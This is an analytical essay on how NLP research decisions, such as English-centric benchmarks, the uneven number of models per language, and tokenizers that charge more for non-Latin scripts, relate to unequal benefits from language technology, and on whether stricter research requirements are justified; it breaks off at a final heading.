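# How NLP research can reinforce social and cultural inequality, and whether that justifies stricter research requirements

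## NLP research, unequal benefit and research requirements

Natural language processing (NLP) is the field that builds and studies software for written and spoken human language, such as machine translation, speech recognition and chatbots. Current chatbots run on language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict and produce text. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) runs the field's main conferences, and researchers who survey the field usually search its online archive, the ACL Anthology, for papers.

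People do not benefit equally from NLP software. It tends to work best in English and a few other widely written languages, and within English it works best for people whose writing resembles its training text. Some researchers think that ordinary research decisions widen these gaps, and some of them want stricter research requirements, meaning conditions that a project or paper must meet before anyone funds, reviews or publishes it. Their case depends on how a research decision, such as the choice of language for a standard test, leads to worse service for some people.

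### From a test set to a product

NLP researchers produce datasets (collections of text or speech, often labeled by people), benchmarks (standard tests for comparing systems), models, and methods for training and using them. Other researchers and companies build on this work.

Whoever chooses the language of a popular benchmark influences, intentionally or not, what many other people try to improve. A high score on a well-known benchmark brings publicity and helps a career, and researchers report that they choose projects partly by what data they can get. *A Material Lens on Coloniality in NLP* (Held, Harris and colleagues, 2023) traces the influence of benchmarks to the late 1980s and early 1990s, when DARPA, the US military's research agency, encouraged the researchers it funded to attend workshops built around shared tasks.

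MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, has long served as a general test of language models. Its questions come from English sources, and some of its subjects, such as US history and US law, are specifically American. Developers who wanted scores in other languages often machine-translated the questions. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) reports that, in a sample of 2,850 questions reviewed by 200 annotators, 28% required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Of the questions requiring geographical knowledge, 84.9% concerned North America or Europe. A model with perfect Yoruba would lose marks on the Yoruba version if it knew little about the United States, and a developer who tuned the model to raise that score would partly be teaching it American history. The paper raises this as a risk but does not show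 that any developer did it. It does show that the choice of questions affects which models look best, because the rankings of 14 models changed more on the culture-bound questions than on the rest.

MMLU is typical in this respect. In *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) audited 51 multilingual benchmarks containing 242 datasets. They counted each language in each dataset as one entry, and 56% of the entries were translations from English. The ten best-resourced languages had tests for a median of 14 kinds of task. Most low-resource languages had tests for one to three kinds, and almost no safety tests. A language is low-resource if it has little digital text, speech or software to build on, however many people speak it.

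Anthropic's *Multilingual support* reports how the company's Claude models perform on the improved test set that Singh and colleagues released in 42 languages. It gives each model's score in a language as a percentage of the same model's score in English. For Yoruba, Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, reaches 98.5%, and the small Claude Haiku 5.5 reaches 87.0%. If both models got 90 questions out of 100 right in English, they would get about 89 and 78 right in Yoruba. An earlier version of the page, which used a different translation of MMLU, put Yoruba between 52.7% and 80.3% depending on the model. The gap with English has therefore narrowed a great deal, although the two tables are not strictly comparable.

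The remaining gap depends heavily on which model a person can get. *HealMed* (2026) compared models on medical questions in nine languages. In Thai, Swahili and Zulu, the proprietary models averaged between 79% and 84% accuracy, while no open-source or specialised medical model got above 60%. In *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, Oladimeji, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) put matched questions about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis to six models in English and in Hausa, a language of northern Nigeria and the Sahel. Two Hausa speakers scored the answers from 2 (correct) down to -1 (actively harmful). Five small models that can run offline on a local computer fell from an average of 1.57 in English to -0.03 in Hausa, while one leading commercial model fell only from 2.00 to 1.75. The study is small, with 128 answers, and the second scorer put the local models slightly above zero, but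 both scorers found the same wide difference between the two classes of model. Oladimeji and colleagues attribute the failure to the class of model, not to Hausa. That seems a little too simple, since the same small models did well in English and failed only when the language was also poorly supported.

The near-perfect scores may also be misleading. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) reports that scores on popular multilingual benchmarks correlate closely with scores on English reasoning, and that the tested models mostly reason in English whatever language the user writes in. A model may therefore answer a Yoruba multiple-choice question correctly and still write poor Yoruba.

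It is hard to say how much of this results from the choice of an English test. Yoruba has far less text online than English, and no choice of benchmark would have changed that. The English test contributed by making weakness in Yoruba easy to overlook and giving developers little reason to fix it, but it was probably not the largest cause.

### Kinds of harm and kinds of gap

An allocational harm is a worse service (such as wrong answers about malaria), a higher price or a lost opportunity for a group. A representational harm demeans, stereotypes or erases a group or its way of speaking. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) used this distinction to classify research on bias, but they counted differences in system performance as representational harms. A patient who gets bad advice because she asked in Hausa has lost something as concrete as a rejected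 loan applicant has, so it makes more sense to count worse performance as allocational.

The distinction matters for writing rules because reviewers can ask for error rates and prices, but representational harms are harder to define. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026) is evidence that researchers are still working out what one of these harms, erasure, should mean in the field. Blodgett and colleagues nevertheless insist that representational harms matter in themselves, not only when they lead to a lost job or loan, because beliefs about a way of speaking often become beliefs about its speakers.

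Some gaps lie between languages, such as English and Hausa, and others between groups who share a language. The best-studied example of the second kind is African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans speak, but class matters too. *The AI Gap* (Bassignana, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2025) surveyed 1,000 people in the United Kingdom and the United States and collected 6,482 requests they had typed into chatbots. People who placed themselves low on the social ladder used chatbots less often and wrote longer requests, averaging 27.0 words against 18.4 for those who placed themselves near the top. A developer who learns mainly from the requests of frequent users will therefore learn from a skewed sample, though the requests alone cannot show whether chatbots serve poorer users worse.

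Measures that reduce inequality between languages can leave inequality within a language unchanged, or even widen it. For example, collecting more Yoruba data doesn't help speakers of African American English (AAE). And because papers on AAE usually use only English data and tests, a rule that discouraged research on English would also discourage research on AAE.

### Problems that the literature names

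Much of the vocabulary for these problems comes from *The Social Impact of Natural Language Processing* (Hovy and Spruit, 2016), which links each problem to a stage of research. At the time, a search of the ACL's archive for "ethic" and its derivatives returned three results.

Exclusion starts in the data, because every collection of text comes from particular people and standard training methods assume that all future text will resemble it. Models then do worse for everyone else, and Hovy and Spruit cite lower accuracy for young people and ethnic minorities. Overgeneralisation is a modelling problem. A program that predicts a user's age or gender from their writing will sometimes be wrong. The result may be a misaddressed email, but the same technique can be used to predict religion or sexual orientation. Hovy and Spruit suggest asking whether a false answer would be worse than no answer.

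Researchers' choice of topics can overexpose some groups and underexpose others. Overexposure occurs when study after study reports that one group's language is hard to process, which may lead readers to think of the group as difficult or abnormal. Underexposure occurs when researchers neglect a group or its language. In a sample of Twitter posts from 2013, 11 of the 31 most frequent languages had no treebank, a collection of sentences with their grammar marked that was then a basic resource for building language software. English had ready-made tools, which made new ideas easier to try in English, and this work produced more tools for English.

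Hovy and Spruit thought technical fixes could address exclusion and overgeneralisation, for instance by reducing the dominant group's share of the training data. They saw careful research design as the only remedy for exposure. This matters for research requirements because a check on the finished paper comes after researchers have chosen the topic and language.

Blodgett and colleagues read 146 papers on "bias" in NLP and found that many never explained what was harmful, to whom, or why. Authors used "racial bias" both for systems that link African American names with unpleasant words and for systems that rate tweets in AAE as offensive, although the first concerns text about Black people and the second concerns text by them. Thirty papers gave allocational harm as a motive, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it.

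NLP researchers had paid little attention to race itself. *A Survey of Race, Racism, and Anti-Racism in NLP* (Field, Waseem and colleagues, 2021) found 79 papers in the ACL Anthology that dealt with it in any depth. None concerned machine translation or coreference resolution (working out which words refer to the same person or thing), although researchers had already studied other biases in both tasks. The papers reported racial bias in data, in the labels people attach to it, in models and in their output. Researchers who looked for racial bias usually found it, though studies that find none are less likely to be published. Field and colleagues go further than most by arguing that each improvement for the languages of white Americans and Europeans increases technological inequality, and that papers reporting such improvements rarely mention this. But an improvement increases inequality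 only if it does not carry over to other people, which Field and colleagues do not test.

Social class has received even less attention. In *Impoverished Language Technology*, Cercas Curry, Talat and Hovy (2024) searched titles and abstracts in the same archive and found only about 20 papers on socio-economic status. Some measured it by income, some by education, and one by restaurant prices. The search will have missed some papers, but hardly enough to change the conclusion that NLP research rarely studies class.

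Later surveys suggest that attention has grown faster than rigour. Karamolegkou, Borah and colleagues (2025), in *NLP for Social Good*, analysed 47,000 ACL papers and found that work on inclusion and the harms of AI had grown fastest, while poverty remained a minor topic. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) extends the discussion to speech, which Blodgett and colleagues had left out, and repeats their warning against treating bias as only a dataset imbalance. Tint (2026), in *NLP needs Diversity outside of 'Diversity'*, reports that diversity among researchers is concentrated in fairness and ethics and has hardly reached the field's core areas.

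In the most telling follow-up, *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, Ghosh and Wilson (2025) reviewed 189 papers on bias in AI from a ten-year period. Nearly 80% of the papers studied gender and 30% race, and about one in ten said how to apply its findings to real systems. In total, 155 papers gave no working definition of bias, and 94 of those appeared in the last five years, after Blodgett and colleagues had asked authors to supply one. Without the total number of papers in each period, it is unclear whether this omission became less common. But it continued even though the appeal had been cited more than 1,400 times, which is some evidence that advice alone changes little.

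### Requirements from weak to strong

Requirements differ in how much they leave to the researcher.

| Requirement | How it works |
|---|---|
| Disclosure | Authors must state certain facts, such as which languages they studied. |
| Review that can reject | Reviewers assess possible harm, and the conference or journal can turn the paper down. |
| Review before funding | A board assesses the project before it starts and can withhold the money. |
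| Quota or charge | A funder or publisher limits one kind of research or makes it more expensive. |
| Ban | Researchers may not carry out or publish one kind of research for a set time. |

Disclosure takes little effort, but many authors skip it when no rule requires it. Uppadhyay and colleagues found that only 8 of the 51 benchmarks in their study reported the annotators' origin, ethnicity or education. Disclosure also depends on agreement about what to report, and there is none for social class. A much stricter proposal would ban research on English for a year.

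The model for reviewing projects before they start comes from medicine, where institutional review boards approve or reject experiments on people. Hovy and Spruit explain that most NLP research has not gone through such boards because they examine research that directly involves human subjects, and researchers who work on existing text seldom have any. Extending the boards' remit would not be enough, because they exist to protect people who take part in a study, and a Hausa speaker who uses a bad medical chatbot has not taken part in one.

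### Three tests for a requirement

Evidence of a gap justifies a rule about research only if research causes or enlarges the gap. The gap may also have other causes. Held and colleagues list internet access, keyboards and the encoding of scripts, which all determine how much digital text a language has, and Hovy and Spruit point to the size of the English-speaking market. Research on English can also benefit users who speak other languages or belong to other groups, an effect known as spillover. The useful comparison is with what those users would have had if researchers had made different choices, but hardly any study measures that.

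A requirement must therefore address the cause of the inequality. A conference can reject a paper, but it has no power over a company that trains a model without submitting a paper. If the cause is researchers' choice of topic, a form they fill in on the day of submission comes too late to change much, unless they expect it and plan accordingly.

The last test is who bears the burden. Requiring researchers to test every system in five languages would be a small expense for a large company but might be prohibitive for a university group in Nigeria, the kind of group such a rule would presumably be meant to help. A rule can also burden users if it delays or prevents work that would have reached them.

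## The gap between languages: AI resources for 6,003 languages

*Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues, 2026) counts the language models and datasets made for 6,003 languages. These are all the languages with a known location and at least one documented word. The counts come from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models and datasets. To track changes, the researchers used archived copies of the site from each December between 2020 and 2025.

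Developers who upload a model can list the languages it handles, so the number of models for a language is a rough measure of how much work people have put into that language. As a check, Occhini and colleagues compared the site with the ACL Anthology and found that papers were spread across languages in much the same way as the models.

### The power law and the Gini coefficient

The number of models per language roughly follows a power law. If languages are ranked from most models to fewest, the language at rank k has about C/k^α models, where C is the number for the top language and α determines how steeply the numbers fall. For example, if the top language has 1,000 models and α is 1, the second has 500, the tenth has 100 and the hundredth has 10.

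A single curve did not fit the actual counts well. Down to about rank 116, which belongs to Maithili, a language of India and Nepal, the exponent is 0.89, meaning a language has about 54% as many models as the language at half its rank number. Below that rank, the exponent is 1.69 and the share falls to about 31%. Nearly all the languages above that rank are official languages of a state or an international body, with schools, publishers and government offices that produce text. English has about ten times as many models as the curve predicts for the top rank.

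The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, can also measure how concentrated models are in a few languages. It is 0 if every language has the same number of models and comes close to 1 if one language out of many has them all. The formula is G = Σ|xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²m), where xᵢ is the number of models for language i, n is the number of languages, m is the average number of models per language, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of languages. For four languages with 97, 1, 1 and 1 models, the average is 25 and six ordered pairs differ by 96, so G = (6 × 96) / (2 × 4² × 25) = 0.72.

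Occhini and colleagues calculated a Gini coefficient of 0.910 for the distribution of models across languages, the same as if 9 languages in every 100 shared all the models equally and the other 91 had none. This understates the concentration, because a model that lists dozens or hundreds of languages is counted once for each, however little it learned of that language. When the group counted only resources made for a single language, the coefficient rose to 0.966, as if three or four languages in 100 shared everything equally.

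The group concludes that the divide is widening exponentially. English gained up to 50,000 models in a year, while languages at the bottom, such as Kuanyama in Namibia and Angola, gained about four. But a difference in numbers can grow while inequality stays the same. If one language has 1,000 models and another has 10, and both double, the difference grows from 990 to 1,980 but the Gini coefficient does not change. English has pulled further ahead of the curve, so its share has probably grown. Among the other languages, the counts show that those at the bottom have not caught up, but not that they are falling further behind.

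### Breton, Igbo and the number of speakers

Languages with more speakers tend to have more models, but the link is weak. Among 1,732 languages with at least one model, a language with ten times as many speakers as another has on average only about twice as many models. On logarithmic scales, differences in the number of speakers account for about 30% of the variation in the number of models. Leaving out the 20 most spoken languages hardly changes these results.

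Breton, with about 200,000 speakers in France, has as many models as Igbo, which has about 31 million speakers, most of them in Nigeria. Nigerian Pidgin has about 85 million speakers and ten models. European languages tend to have more models than expected for their number of speakers, as do Latin, Ancient Greek and Old English, which have no native speakers.

The inequality is older than current chatbots. Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020), in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion in the NLP World*, sorted languages into six classes by how much plain text and labeled data each had. A handful of languages, including English, were in the top class, the "Winners", while the great majority were in the bottom class, the "Left-Behinds".

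Occhini and colleagues acknowledge that these counts measure effort, not model quality. They also searched the ACL Anthology for benchmarks and found that a language ranked about 196th or lower is more likely than not to have none. The search was conservative and will have missed some, but for thousands of languages there is probably no published way to tell whether the models work. The counts also largely leave out leading commercial chatbots, because their makers do not upload them to Hugging Face. An Igbo speaker who can use one of these chatbots may be better off than the ten or so models for a neighbouring language would suggest.

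*Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages* (Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig, 2022) proposes a measure closer to what users receive. It divides a system's score in each language by the best possible score, then takes a weighted average across languages. A language with n speakers gets a weight proportional to n^τ. Every speaker counts equally if τ is 1, and every language counts equally if τ is 0.

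If a system scores 100% in a language with 90 million speakers, 50% in one with 9 million and 0% in one with 1 million, its average score is 94.5% when speakers count equally and 50% when languages count equally. Weighting by speakers makes an improvement in Igbo worth about 150 times as much as the same improvement in Breton. That seems right if the aim is to help as many people as possible, but it gives almost no weight to the languages closest to dying out.

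### How well current models work

The best current models' test scores differ far less between languages than the counts on Hugging Face do. *DeepSEA* (Han, Mishra et al., 2026) compares models in 12 Southeast Asian languages, using professional translations of standard tests. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 99.2% of school mathematics problems in English and averaged 96.4% in the eight lower-resource languages, which include Burmese, Khmer and Lao. On science questions it scored 86.5% in English and 86.1% in those languages. Han and colleagues did the work at Google, but the OpenAI and Anthropic models they tested also lost less than four points in either subject.

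Smaller models that anyone can download did much worse. Gemma 3 27B fell from 96.0% to 83.6% in mathematics, and Qwen2.5-7B, a 2024 model small enough for a good laptop, fell from 93.2% to 36.2%. SEA-LION, a model of Gemma's size adapted to the region, scored 83.8%, so adaptation barely helped on this test.

In Anthropic's current table, Claude Fable 5.2 reaches 99.2% of its English score in both Bengali and Swahili, while the small Haiku 5.5 reaches 95.4% of its English score in Bengali and 94.0% in Swahili.

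The gaps are wider when a model has to write in the language. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* tested models by having them translate texts through a sequence of languages and back, with an automatic judge scoring the results. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 93.0 on sequences of well-resourced languages and 79.4 on low-resource ones. The next best model on the low-resource sequences scored 64.4. On the hard questions in *M-GATE* (2026), which tests translation, GPT-5.5 scored 0.88 for Maltese and 0.64 for Quechua.

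People also use models as agents that carry out multi-step tasks, such as searching someone's email and then changing their calendar. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) machine-translated a set of such tasks from English into ten languages and counted a task as solved if one of three attempts succeeded. All seven agents did worse outside English, by 8.8 to 18.4 percentage points. The strongest, Claude Opus 4.7, solved 82.7% of the tasks in English and an average of 73.6% in the other languages.

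Some of that loss came from the test itself. In one task, the user asked for events whose "titles" began with a certain word, and the Spanish, Chinese and Japanese translations turned these into job titles. Caciolai and colleagues estimate that translation errors caused about 35% of the gap for Claude Opus 4.7, faulty grading about 10%, and real mistakes by the model about 55%. The model did arithmetic as well as in English, but it more often took the wrong number of actions or wrote an unacceptable reply. All ten languages are widely spoken, such as Hindi, Turkish and German, so the gap is presumably wider for Khmer or Yoruba.

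### Whether progress in English reached other languages

Field and colleagues did not test whether speakers of other languages also benefit when models improve in English. One way to test this is to compare successive generations of models.

OpenAI's 2024 system card for GPT-4o reports the percentage of simple science questions that three generations of models answered correctly.

| Model | English | Swahili | Hausa | Yoruba |
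|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 80.3 | 62.1 | 26.1 | 27.3 |
| GPT-4 | 89.7 | 83.5 | 28.8 | 31.7 |
| GPT-4o | 94.8 | 86.5 | 75.4 | 65.8 |

Most questions offer four answers, so guessing would score about 25%. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor by 9 points in English and 21 in Swahili, but its scores in Hausa and Yoruba were still close to chance. GPT-4o then gained 5 points in English and 47 in Hausa, narrowing a gap that in 2023 had given fair reason to say progress was leaving Hausa speakers behind.

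Later models continued the trend, though not steadily. In an older version of Anthropic's table, the Yoruba score rose from 64.9% of the English score for Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 76.7% for Sonnet 3.7, probably in part because the newer model could reason at length before answering. It then stayed level at 76.4% for Sonnet 4, while Opus 4, the largest model in that table, reached 78.9%. Today's small Haiku 5.5 reaches 87.0%, although on a different translation of the test. Slator's *ChatGPT5 Multilingual Performance* (2025) reports that the reasoning version of GPT-5 was only marginally better than OpenAI's earlier o3 in Swahili and Yoruba, and slightly worse in French and German.

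*M-GATE* includes scores for languages that most tests leave out. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, the score for Tigrinya rose from 0.58 to 0.77, for Dzongkha from 0.61 to 0.78 and for Quechua from 0.50 to 0.64. The score for Maltese, which GPT-5 already translated well, slipped from 0.90 to 0.88. The largest gains were in languages where GPT-5 was weak, although Kinyarwanda did not improve, going from 0.68 to 0.67.

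*Are Multilingual Models Improving?* (Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues, 2026) explains that these comparisons can mislead, because a model that does poorly in English has little room to score lower in other languages. On one exam-style test, the small Gemma 3 1B scored 2.7 points lower in other languages than in English, while the much larger Gemma 3 27B scored 6.4 points lower. The larger model looks less equal, but it carries over more of its English ability to other languages.

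To correct for this, Bajpai and colleagues put each question to a model ten times in each language and record how often it answers correctly. They then fit a straight line through zero that predicts success in the other languages from success in the source language, which is English in two of their three tests. The slope is their measure of transfer. If the slope is 0.9, a model that always answers a question correctly in English answers it correctly nine times out of ten in the other languages. The slopes for the two Gemma models are 0.58 and 0.77.

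They applied the measure to 20 models. The median slope rose from 0.90 in older models to 0.97 in newer ones on school mathematics, and from 0.75 to 0.93 on the exam-style test. It showed no clear improvement on the third test, where models must answer questions in one language about facts from Wikipedia articles that exist only in another, without searching the web. Models seem to have become much better at reasoning in many languages, but no better at recalling in one language a fact they learned in another. Bajpai and colleagues warn that newer models may have been trained on some of the test questions, which would make the improvement look larger than it is.

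The same correction changes how to read a result from Caciolai and colleagues. They tested four sizes of the model Qwen 3.5 as agents, found that the gap between English and the other languages grew from 8.1 points in the weakest to 12.7 in the strongest, and concluded that larger models do not close it. But their figures imply that performance in the other languages rose from about 55% of the English level to about 60%, so the gap shrank slightly as a proportion.

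The measured gap between languages also depends on how hard the test is. *XLGoBench* (2026) compares languages on puzzles of adjustable difficulty. On easy puzzles, every language scored close to 100%. Differences appeared only at intermediate difficulty, and were largest in Tamil and Telugu. On any fixed test, the gap will therefore seem to disappear once the test becomes easy for models. This is roughly what has happened since 2023. The gap has nearly closed on exam questions for people who can use the best models, but it remains for newer and harder uses such as agents.

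So low-resource languages did gain, but it is less clear that research on English was the reason. Developers also added text in other languages and sometimes set out to improve performance in them. In *XLGoBench*, Gemma 4 31B, whose developer emphasises multilingual use, had the smallest average gaps between languages, and the Chinese model GLM-5.1 did better in Chinese than in English on one type of puzzle. Both results suggest that it matters which languages a developer concentrates on. But Bajpai and colleagues found that the Gemma models transferred less well than Gemini 3 Flash, despite the emphasis on multilingual use.

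The best evidence for real spillover comes from how models solve problems. Han and colleagues found that models reasoned better about questions in Southeast Asian languages when told to reason in English, especially when the language was low-resource. That makes sense if the models learned much of their reasoning from English and apply it to other languages. This transfer was not certain to work. In *Why You Should Do NLP Beyond English*, Ruder (2020) warned that the field had fitted its methods to English, and noted that 48% of the grammatical categories in a standard atlas of languages occur only in languages from the three least-resourced of Joshi and colleagues' classes. Six years later, his warning holds up better for small models than for large ones.

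Spillover through English can also make questions in other languages more expensive. Bajpai and colleagues found that Gemini models usually wrote 15 to 20% more reasoning text for these questions, and providers usually charge by the token, a unit that is often a piece of a word.

### Research choices, text, states and wealth

Occhini and colleagues looked for characteristics that predict how many models a language has. The strongest predictor was whether the language has a translation of the Bible, which for many small languages is one of the few long texts that also exist in other languages. The number of speakers and the amount of translated text and recorded speech were also predictive. The researchers then combined 24 characteristics into two scores, one for data and other AI resources and one for wealth, education and internet access. The two scores predicted the number of models about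 equally well. These are correlations, and the one with data and AI resources is partly circular, since researchers who work on a language also produce data for it.

Researchers have little control over how much text the web contains in each language. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?*, published in August 2026, compares the number of speakers of each language with the number of web addresses in it. English accounts for nearly half of all addresses, and some languages of poorer countries have few even though hundreds of millions of people speak them. The World Bank infers that AI will be less accurate in those languages, but it did not test any models.

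Bengali is a good test of that inference. *Structural Silence* (Roy and Roy, 2026) reports that it has roughly 285 million speakers but less than 0.5% of the web's content. The paper attributes this shortage more to decisions about funding and institutions than to any technical obstacle, and it is right that the number of speakers cannot explain it. Yet Claude Fable 5.2 does almost as well on exam questions in Bengali as in English. A small share of the web can evidently be enough if it still amounts to billions of words. But better methods alone may not do much for languages with very little text in total.

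State policy affects how much text and how many models a language has. Governments decide which languages schools teach and officials write in, and this probably explains much of the break at rank 116. Occhini and colleagues attribute the many models for Finland's small Saami languages to the European Union's support for minority languages. National wealth without such support does little for a country's smaller languages. At least one model exists for 14.7% of Nigeria's languages, compared with 14% in the United States and 6.8% in Australia.

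Wealth matters more than language for whether people can use the models at all. *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence* (Mahler, Wang and Weber, 2026) reports that in May 2025 internet users in high-income countries visited ChatGPT nearly 50 times as often as those in low-income countries. In low-income countries, a 5-gigabyte mobile data package costs more than 15% of an average person's total budget. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study that tried to isolate the effect of language, estimates that the share of people using AI is about 20% lower in countries with low-resource languages than their economic and demographic conditions would predict. The two studies measure different things, but the income gap is so much larger than the language gap that most of the difference in use would probably remain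 even if every model worked perfectly in every language.

Research choices explain a smaller part of the gap, and they are easiest to see where the other explanations fail. Microsoft released a translation system for Klingon, a language invented for *Star Trek*, in 2013, when Igbo and Somali had none. Latin and Esperanto are popular with researchers partly because clean, free text is available, but almost no native speakers need the software. Moroccan Arabic has tens of millions of speakers in a country with adequate infrastructure, but developers have tended to work on standard written Arabic instead.

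Occhini and colleagues identify 597 languages, most of them in Africa and Asia, that have fewer than three models or other language technologies although they seem to have the data or infrastructure needed to build more. If stricter research requirements could redirect work to any languages, it would be to ones like these. The number depends on the group's definition of readiness, which was based partly on a survey of experts. It also does not show whether speakers want the technologies, a question that Occhini and colleagues say only the communities themselves can answer.

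## Why the same sentence costs more in some languages

Companies that sell access to language models usually charge by the token, and the same sentence can take several times as many tokens in one language as in another. The difference comes from the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens before the model processes it. Developers design the tokenizer, so their technical choices affect this gap more directly than they affect most gaps in test scores.

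### How developers build a tokenizer

Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. Computers store text as bytes, and a byte has 256 possible values, so the vocabulary starts with 256 tokens. A program then goes through a large collection of training text and counts which two neighbouring pieces occur together most often. In English, an early candidate is "t" and "h", which the program adds to the vocabulary as the single piece "th" before counting again. Soon "th" and "e" become "the". This continues until the vocabulary reaches a size the developers chose in advance, often between 100,000 and 260,000 tokens. The tokenizer splits new text by applying the same merges in the same order. The documentation of OpenAI's tokenizer library, *tiktoken 0.14.0*, gives the example of "encoding", which typically becomes "encod" and "ing".

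A language that is rare in the training text gets few merges. Suppose the text contains 90 times as much English as Telugu, a language of southern India. A combination of letters that occurs once in every 1,000 characters of Telugu then has the same count as one that occurs once in every 90,000 characters of English, so the program will merge the letters of fairly unusual English words before it merges common Telugu syllables. Odd material in the training text can also take up space in the vocabulary. *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues, 2023) points out that GPT-2's tokenizer has a single token for "rawdownloadcloneembedreportprint" but breaks the ordinary Arabic word for "why" into separate letters.

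Non-Latin scripts are at a greater disadvantage because their characters take more bytes. In UTF-8, the standard encoding, an unaccented Latin letter takes one byte, a Cyrillic or Arabic letter takes two, and a Chinese, Telugu or Burmese character takes three. The program may therefore need two merges to reassemble a single three-byte character. In Shan, a language of Myanmar, one word for "you" is a consonant with three marks, or 12 bytes. GPT-4's tokenizer splits it into nine tokens, while the English "you" is one.

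Bambara, a West African language, shows the effect of script most clearly because people write it in both Latin letters and the N'Ko script. In *The African Language Tax*, Somide (2026) found that a recent OpenAI tokenizer needs 2.41 tokens per word for Bambara in Latin letters and 10.86 in N'Ko. N'Ko probably needs more tokens both because its characters take more bytes and because N'Ko text is scarce online. More text would not remove the whole difference, though. In *Do All Languages Cost the Same?*, Ahia, Kumar and colleagues (2023) trained tokenizers on translations of the same text, so every language had equal content, and some scripts still needed more tokens at every vocabulary size they tried.

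### One sentence in three languages

OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) gives token counts for a short greeting in 20 languages, using o200k_base, the tokenizer OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o and also uses for GPT-5. The prices and input limit below come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the page for one of its recent top models. Input costs $10 per million tokens, and each request can contain up to 922,000 input tokens. The page does not name the model's tokenizer, so the table assumes that it is still o200k_base.

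| | English | Hindi | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the sentence | 24 | 31 | 45 |
| Ratio to English | 1.00 | 1.29 | 1.88 |
| Price of 10,000 such sentences, sent separately | $2.40 | $3.10 | $4.50 |
| Price of 10,000 such sentences, sent as one document | $2.40 | $6.20 | $9.00 |
| Share of the input limit that the document uses | 26% | 34% | 49% |

The document costs so much more in Hindi and Telugu because OpenAI doubles the input price of any request above 272,000 tokens. Only the English version stays below that threshold, so a token ratio of 1.88 becomes a price ratio of 3.75. In *The Invisible Language Tax*, Serval (2026) used Google's prices to simulate the same effect for an agent that resends its whole history at every step. The French version crossed Google's threshold at step 29 and the English one at step 41. Between those points, each French step cost 2.8 times as much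 as its English equivalent.

The greeting is an easy case, at 23 tokens in Russian and 24 in English, but longer Russian texts usually need more tokens than their English versions. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) used 2,009 professionally translated sentences, which average 26.09 tokens in English on the same tokenizer. The Hindi versions took 1.57 times as many tokens as the English, and the Telugu versions 1.94 times as many. The figure was 5.01 times for Odia, which has its own script, and 13.72 times for Santali in the Ol Chiki script, or about 358 tokens for an average sentence.

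### The studies of 2023

Two groups measured the problem independently in 2023. Petrov and colleagues took about 2,000 sentences translated into 200 languages, ran them through many tokenizers, and divided each language's token count by the count for English. On the tokenizer that ChatGPT and GPT-4 then used, the ratio was about 1.5 for Portuguese, 3.0 for Arabic, 11.7 for Burmese and 15.0 for Shan. Tokenizers for French, German and Vietnamese models also handled English more efficiently than any other foreign language, including Catalan in the French case and Dutch in the German one, probably because many documents in other languages contain some English.

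Ahia and colleagues tested ChatGPT on summarising, fact-checking and similar tasks in 22 languages, and found that the same content cost customers up to five times as much as in English. ChatGPT accepted only 4,096 tokens at the time, so most Telugu and Amharic articles in one summarising test left no room for even one worked example, although such examples usually improved results in other languages.

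Ahia and colleagues also compared costs with the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. Languages of less developed countries tended to cost more, with correlations between -0.41 and -0.60. They conclude that poorer people pay more for a worse service. Their evidence on price is good, but on quality it is mixed. Results were better for more developed countries in fact-checking but worse in one of the summarising tests.

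### Tokenizers in 2025 and 2026

Newer tokenizers have reduced most of these ratios, though by very different amounts. Arimbur and colleagues tested nine tokenizers on the languages of India. Four of the tokenizers came from Sarvam AI, which builds models for those languages.

| Language | GPT-4 | Mistral | GPT-4o and GPT-5 | Sarvam-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary size | 100,277 | 131,072 | 200,019 | 262,144 |
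| Hindi | 4.78 | 1.79 | 1.57 | 1.31 |
| Telugu | 8.32 | 2.27 | 1.94 | 1.46 |
| Odia | 12.48 | 12.93 | 5.01 | 1.43 |
| Santali | 12.76 | 12.45 | 13.72 | 1.81 |
| Mizo | 1.96 | 1.87 | 1.81 | 1.78 |

OpenAI's newer tokenizer cut the ratio for Hindi by two thirds but slightly raised it for Santali. The ratio for Mizo, which uses Latin letters, has never been very high, but it hardly fell.

Serval compared seven current tokenizers on news translated into 124 languages and varieties. The median language needed between 1.69 and 2.15 times as many tokens as English, depending on the tokenizer, and even French needed 1.31 to 1.58 times as many. Khmer's ratio ranged from 2.43 with Google's Gemma 3 tokenizer to 14.32 with Mistral's. *M-GATE* also found Google's tokenizer the most even, with a ratio of at most 3.4 for any script tested. Somide found that Amharic, an African language, needs 7.36 times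 as many tokens per word as English with o200k_base and 2.47 times as many with Gemma 4's tokenizer.

These differences between companies are the best evidence that the high ratios are avoidable. One existing tokenizer uses 1.43 times as many tokens for Odia as for English, while others use five or thirteen times as many.

### What the remedies cost

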